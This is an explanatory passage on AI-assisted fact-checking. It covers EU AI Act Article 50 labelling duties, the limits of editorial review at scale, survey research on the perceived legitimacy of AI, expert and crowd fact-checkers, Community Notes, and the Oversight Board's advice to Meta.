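The duty to label falls on the publisher because journalists working under its instructions don't count as separate users of the system, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*. Hiring a freelancer doesn't shift the duty either. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the lower amount applies, so a fact-checking company with a turnover of €1 million could be fined up to €30,000.

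This fine is for a missing label, not for a false statement. A publisher could review an AI-written article properly, miss an error and still comply with Article 50(4), though it might be liable for the error under national law, such as defamation law. An accurate article that nobody reviewed would break the rule if it had no label.

The exception applies only to text, so a newsroom must still label a deepfake it has made, even if an editor approved it. The Commission also doesn't regard a chatbot's news summary as published if only the person who asked for it can see it. This part of the law therefore wouldn't apply to a fact-checking organisation's chatbot that gave such answers to thousands of people without an editor reading any of them, though a separate rule covers telling people that they are dealing with an AI system.

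Enforcement will be difficult because a careful review and a careless one both produce an article without a label. A regulator that receives a complaint will need evidence of what the editor did. Dated comments, a list of checked sources and the changes between drafts would be more convincing than a ticked box. Signatories to the Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, are expected to have policies for review before publication. IRIS's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that media organisations can rely on their existing editorial procedures. That saves them work, but a procedure designed for ten articles a day may not be adequate for 300.

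### When there are too many drafts to read

Editors' approval can become a formality as output grows. An editor who spends seven hours a day reading drafts has 42 minutes per article if she reviews ten, about four minutes if she reviews 100, and 84 seconds if she reviews 300. In 84 seconds she can notice an odd sentence but can't check sources.

A limit on output per editor deals with this directly. If a proper review takes 40 minutes, the organisation can publish about ten AI-assisted articles per editor per day and has to hire more editors to publish more. The limit needs to reflect the difficulty of the articles, since one like the pump check could take a whole day. The drawback is that some useful articles won't appear, and managers will be tempted to raise the limit when money is short. The limit may be easier for fact-checkers to accept than for newsrooms, because matching software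 can attach one article to many copies of a false post. Fact-checkers therefore gain less from publishing hundreds of articles, provided that somebody also checks the matching.

Sampling takes less time, but it is better suited to measuring the error rate than to catching errors. Suppose 300 drafts a day include six with serious errors, and an editor carefully reads 30 chosen at random. She will find 0.6 of the errors a day on average, and none on about half of all days. Over 20 working days, however, she will have read 600 drafts and found about 12 errors, enough to estimate that roughly 2% of drafts are bad. She can use that estimate to decide whether the system is good enough to keep using, but most of the errors will still reach readers. Sampling can also be used to check editors. A colleague could re-examine a few approved articles each week to see whether the approvals are reliable.

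Editors can also oversee the system instead of each article. This works best when the input is structured and mistakes are easy to define. For a service that turns river gauge readings into short reports, an editor could approve the wording, test it on a year of old readings and have the software hold back any report in which the water seems to rise five metres in a minute. The editor could also switch the service off. Reading every report of an unchanged river level would add very little. But a slightly inaccurate gauge could put the same mistake in every report, so somebody also has to check the readings against the actual water level.

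This approach doesn't suit the pump claim, because the difficult decisions concern a particular engineer, email and council. Testing on old articles would not show whether it was safe to quote the engineer.

Under the Commission's reading of Article 50(4), sampling and system oversight also don't appear to be enough to avoid a label, because the exception requires review of the text itself. A publisher could label the river reports as AI-generated and publish them without requiring an editor to read each one, while having an editor read the pump article in full. Readers would then know from the label that an editor may never have read the river reports.

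## What makes verification legitimate to the people it affects

Careful editing makes a fact-check more accurate, but the person it contradicts may still ask what right the fact-checker has to judge her. Legitimacy means that the people affected by a decision have reason to accept it, even if they dislike it.

### Legitimacy, accuracy and trust

Suppose the radio caller repeats his claim about the flood pumps on Facebook, and the platform lets the council's press office label posts about the council. The press office correctly labels his post False. The caller still has good reason to reject the decision, because the council has judged its own critic. Even if a fact-checker who read the pump log, heard both sides and published her evidence got the verdict wrong, he would have more reason to accept her authority than the press office's, and to ask her for a correction.

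Trust is also different from legitimacy, because people can trust a source that doesn't deserve it. Some participants did so when DeVerna and colleagues showed them ChatGPT's mistaken fact-checks.

Surveys can measure whether people regard a decision maker as legitimate, but people can be mistaken, and a biased panel with an impressive title might score well. Public opinion still matters, because people who see moderation as unjust may stop following a platform's rules or try to punish offenders themselves, as *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) warns.

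### Five grounds for accepting a decision

Verifiers and their defenders appeal to five main grounds:

- **Expertise.** The person deciding knows how to read a pump log or a medical study.
- **Fair procedure.** The same rules apply to everyone, and the person affected learns the reasons and can reply.
- **Agreement across political divides.** People who usually disagree reach the same conclusion, so one side can't impose it on the other.
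- **Independence.** The person deciding gains nothing from the answer and doesn't depend on anyone who does.
- **Good results.** The decisions are mostly right and prevent harm.

| Verifier | Main grounds | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Platform moderators | Fair procedure, through published rules and appeals | The platform writes the rules, applies them and profits from the posts |
| Professional fact-checkers | Expertise, and a code that requires fairness and independence | Platforms supply much of their income |
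| Newsrooms | Expertise, and an editor who answers for mistakes | Readers may see the outlet as partisan |
| Community Notes | Agreement across political divides | Raters may lack expertise or agree too late |
| AI systems | Good results and an appearance of impartiality | A company controls the system, and the system can't answer for its mistakes |

The grounds for legitimacy can conflict. The vaccine specialist with the most expertise may also receive money from a manufacturer. Requiring broad agreement protects people from a partisan verdict but can delay an urgent warning about an unsafe bridge.

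### Whom Americans would let decide

The most direct evidence on perceived legitimacy comes from *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed 3,000 Americans in July and August 2023 about hypothetical panels that decide whether posts are harmfully misleading. Each participant rated 20 panels on fairness, trustworthiness and similar qualities, assuming that they disagreed with the panel's decision. This tests legitimacy well because people readily accept decisions they like.

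| Who decides | Average rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject | 4.2 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Three journalists | 3.7 |
| Three laypeople, politically balanced | 3.6 |
| Three laypeople from a nationally representative pool | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |

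Lay panels did better when they had 30 members, passed a test of news knowledge and discussed the posts. A nationally representative panel with all three features scored 4.2, level with the subject experts. Increasing the panel from 30 members to 3,000 made no further difference.

Community Notes has only some of these features. Its raters have different viewpoints, but they are volunteers, and most never discuss a note with one another. Martel and colleagues didn't test a rule that requires people with opposing views to agree, which might raise the legitimacy rating. They also didn't define "computer algorithm", and people who now use chatbots every day might rate a named AI system differently.

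An earlier survey suggests that impartiality alone doesn't make moderation seem legitimate. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, participants considered algorithms the most impartial way to moderate Facebook but saw expert panels as more legitimate.

### How people respond to AI fact-checks

Other experiments tell participants that a claim was checked by a person, an AI system or both. The researchers choose which of these participants are told, so the results mostly measure what people assume about AI rather than how well it checks claims.

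In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) tested how 480 people judged corrections about health or society. People thought less of fact-checks attributed to AI than of those attributed to humans, but joint work by people and AI raised their opinion of the quality. If the participants were split evenly among the three sources, about 160 people judged each. A simple difference between groups of that size has to be roughly 0.2 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so these effects were probably at least that large.

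In *Balancing Artificial Intelligence and Human Expertise*, Kim and Lee (2025) compared AI with human experts on hard news, such as politics, and soft news, such as entertainment, in an experiment run separately in Korea and the United States. They conclude that AI fact-checks may be more effective on straightforward hard news, where people value apparent objectivity, and that human help suits the more subjective claims in soft news.

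*When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 291 American adults' trust in AI and human fact-checkers. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* explains that participants assumed AI was objective and accurate but lacked human judgement, and that these assumptions cancelled out. They trusted AI more to spot suspicious wording and people more to piece evidence together. However, with about 145 people per source, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so "equally" in the Penn State title is a little too strong.

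The results on politics are harder to reconcile:

- Myojung Chung and colleagues tested 645 Americans, in an experiment summarised by the Institute for Public Relations. Labels that credited AI or a crowd reduced people's tendency to judge a fact-check by whether it suited their party. Labels that credited human experts, or experts working with AI, did not.
- University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives.
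- Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people. Fact-checks still helped people tell true from false when they knew AI was involved, and in some cases Republicans saw less political bias in them.

These studies addressed different questions. A Republican may find an AI fact-check less biased than a human one and still be just as likely to believe the false story. Crediting an expert alongside the AI may reassure people about quality, as Zhang and colleagues found, but also remind partisans that the expert could have political opinions. The topics differed as well, and the experiments the University of Colorado Boulder described used news from 2020 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Chae and Tewksbury's study is by far the largest of the three, so their finding that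 an AI label doesn't stop a fact-check from working deserves the most weight.

Research is divided on whether users care if a moderator is human. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) cites several studies in which users preferred human moderators, partly because people can recognise emotion, and others in which the type of moderator made no significant difference to perceived fairness or trust.

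Separating advice from authority resolves much of the conflict. Someone might believe an AI correction under a stranger's post but object when an algorithm removes their own post. In the study by Nguyen-Truong and colleagues, 13 of the 22 readers let AI start the analysis but kept the final judgement. The label experiments mostly test advice, while Martel and colleagues asked about authority. A better experiment would apply the same verdict to participants' own posts and vary only who had supposedly reached it.

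Explanations may affect trust in a fact-check more than the choice of fact-checker does. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans misleading posts with either a bare warning or a community note that gave reasons. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for a warning from experts, 0.57 for a warning from the community and 0.63 for a community note. The higher trust in notes therefore seems to come from the reasons. But no group saw an expert's explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would trust a community note more than a fact-checker's article.

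### The charge that fact-checkers are biased

Drolsbach and colleagues cite surveys in which 70% of Republicans and half of all American adults thought fact-checkers were biased. The critics' best argument is that a fact-checker can get every article right and still favour a party by mostly checking its opponents. Showing that the articles are accurate doesn't answer this complaint.

If one party's supporters share twice as many falsehoods, an impartial checker will flag them twice as often, so counting verdicts by party can't show whether checkers are biased. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* cites research showing that Community Notes contributors also flag Republicans' posts as misleading more often than Democrats'. A fairer test would have people with different politics rate the same random sample of claims without seeing who made them.

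Republicans' views are also less hostile than the surveys suggest. In the study by Martel and colleagues, Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did but still preferred them to a basic lay panel. When the lay panel was large, qualified and able to discuss the posts, Republicans preferred it to the experts, while Democrats still preferred the experts. Critics who want ordinary people to decide therefore have some public support if the panel is well designed.

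Community Notes also addresses part of the complaint about censorship. On Meta's platforms, a note doesn't reduce a post's reach or lead to a strike, and contributors can add notes to politicians' posts, which Meta's fact-checking partners aren't allowed to rate.

### What fact-checkers think of Community Notes

The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* mostly liked the idea of Community Notes. They thought volunteers could cover local issues and new claims that professionals miss, and some already followed the notes for leads. One called the system "a good idea that has been badly implemented".

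They complained about who takes part and what the system rewards. Contributors are anonymous and follow no common method, and a "loud minority" can influence what counts as helpful. A fact-checker in Southeast Asia rarely saw notes. Notes also tend to fail on the most disputed subjects, where a false claim may do the most damage. Raters judge whether a note is helpful and aren't asked to put a dangerous rumour about a minority ahead of a mislabelled film clip.

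They also thought notes were too slow. Findings on the effect of notes appear to conflict. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average, while *Fact-checking at a crossroads* cites another that found no significant fall in engagement after X introduced them. Timing could explain the difference. If a post would get 100,000 views without a note, and 80,000 of them come before the note appears, a note that prevents 62% of the rest reduces total views by only about 12%.

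The fact-checkers wanted both systems, and Bozkurt and her co-authors turned their suggestions into a three-part model. AI sorts the posts that users flag, volunteers write quick notes on simple claims, and professionals investigate complex or dangerous claims. Volunteers can pass cases to the professionals. The weak point is the sorting, because software would decide which claims look dangerous before anyone had investigated them.

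Fact-checkers have a stake in this question because Community Notes threatens their income. They may be right, but their stake is a reason to give more weight to complaints that outsiders can check, such as slowness, than to predictions that the notes will fail. Their views on AI note writers were also mostly predictions, because the interviewers asked about AI in Community Notes as an upcoming change.

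### The Oversight Board's advice on expansion

Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out when it expanded Community Notes beyond the United States. The Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, an advisory opinion published on March 26, 2026, neither endorses nor opposes the expansion. It recommends that Meta:

- initially leave out countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies, until it can prove that it protects contributors' identities
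- initially leave out countries with a history of large, coordinated disinformation networks
- leave out countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, and those with persistent obstacles to internet access
- delay the launch where it can't handle the local languages, and avoid launching before major elections if its safeguards are inadequate
- take extreme care where several overlapping divisions drive political violence.

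The last recommendation follows from the scoring algorithm, which infers a main line of disagreement from past ratings. Suppose a country's two largest parties disagree about taxes but share a prejudice against a small ethnic group. A note that falsely accuses the group could win support from both parties, and the algorithm would treat this as agreement across a divide. The group's members might be too few to stop the note, particularly if they have poor internet access.

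The opposite can also happen. An expert told the Board that if contributors in a country split mainly over a football star, the algorithm would learn that division and could miss the political one. The word "helpful" may also change meaning in translation.

The Board gives more weight to harm that notes could cause than to harm they might fail to prevent. A government that identified a contributor could imprison her, whereas a missing note leaves readers with one fewer correction. But missing notes can also matter a great deal. The Board cites an analysis of five accounts that spread falsehoods on X during the 2024 riots in Britain. Only one of the 1,060 posts these accounts published at the height of the riots received a note.

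Much of the Board's evidence comes from X, because Meta gave it only a few summary figures in confidence. X's experience is a reasonable guide to the risks, but Meta's platforms have different users, and Meta told the Board it didn't plan to let AI programs submit notes.

The Board also asked Meta to report every six months on how it applies these criteria to each country. In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated on June 5, 2026, Meta describes its response as "implementing in part". It promises to discuss the format of the reports and to update the Board on its progress and on any criteria it considers, which "may include a risk matrix". This leaves Meta free to launch in a country without explaining how it weighed the risks there. Meta is now testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, and an assessment of each country would be the best evidence that it followed the Board's advice.

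Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that Meta's Oversight Board can be a meaningful check on platform power. The Board exerts that check mostly through publicity, since Meta can decline its recommendations.

As a compromise, some fact-checkers proposed to the Board that Meta automatically approve notes by certified fact-checkers or give their ratings extra weight. Readers would see urgent corrections sooner, but sceptics would lose their main reason to accept a note, which is that people on their own side approved it. Meta could avoid this by publishing such notes under the fact-checker's name and keeping them separate from notes approved by raters.

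### What outsiders can inspect

Civil-society groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation want independent audits, notice to affected users and human review, whoever makes the decisions. York and McSherry argue that accountability must keep pace with automated moderation. People who disagree about fact-checkers' politics can still support these safeguards. But a platform could provide all three while perfectly applying an unfair rule, and a hurried human review may add little.

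X publishes the scoring code and data for Community Notes, so outsiders can recalculate a note's status and test how easily people could manipulate the system. The Board cites research in which 5–20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes. Outsiders can't use the code and data to tell whether a note is true or whether each account belongs to a different person. Meta uses X's open-source algorithm, but it hadn't released the ratings when the Board wrote its opinion, so outsiders could study the method without being able to check the results.

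**Independent audits** can examine what a platform doesn't publish. An auditor with access to internal records could judge a random sample of decisions from scratch, check whether reviewers read the complaints, and look for posts that software never sent for human review. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These audits cover compliance with the Act, so a platform can pass even if many of its fact-check labels are wrong. Because the platform chooses and pays the auditor, the audit is easier to trust if the auditor publishes its methods and draws the sample itself. The Oversight Board's opinion is independent advice rather than an audit, since the Board had no ratings or notes to examine.

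Error rates by language would show whether a system treats some users worse than others. If about 10% of decisions are wrong, an auditor needs to check roughly 860 decisions in a language to estimate its error rate to within two percentage points. For 20 languages, that is about 17,000 decisions, or nearly 2,900 hours at ten minutes each, which a large platform can easily afford. The result still depends on who defines an error. If the reviewers who check the sample share a prejudice with those who made the decisions, they will count a biased decision as correct.

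Funding disclosures show who might have influence over a fact-checker. Many fact-checking organisations depend on money from Meta, so readers have reason to ask how they treat claims about the company. To find out, somebody would have to look beyond the disclosures and compare these organisations' articles about Meta, and the claims they chose not to check, with those of organisations that take no money from it.

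Community Notes contributors don't disclose who employs them, so a reader can't tell whether a note about a company was written by a rival's employee. Publishing contributors' names would fix that, but it could also expose a contributor in a repressive country to arrest. The platform could instead let an auditor check for conflicts of interest in confidence, although contributors would have to trust both the auditor and the platform to keep their names secret.
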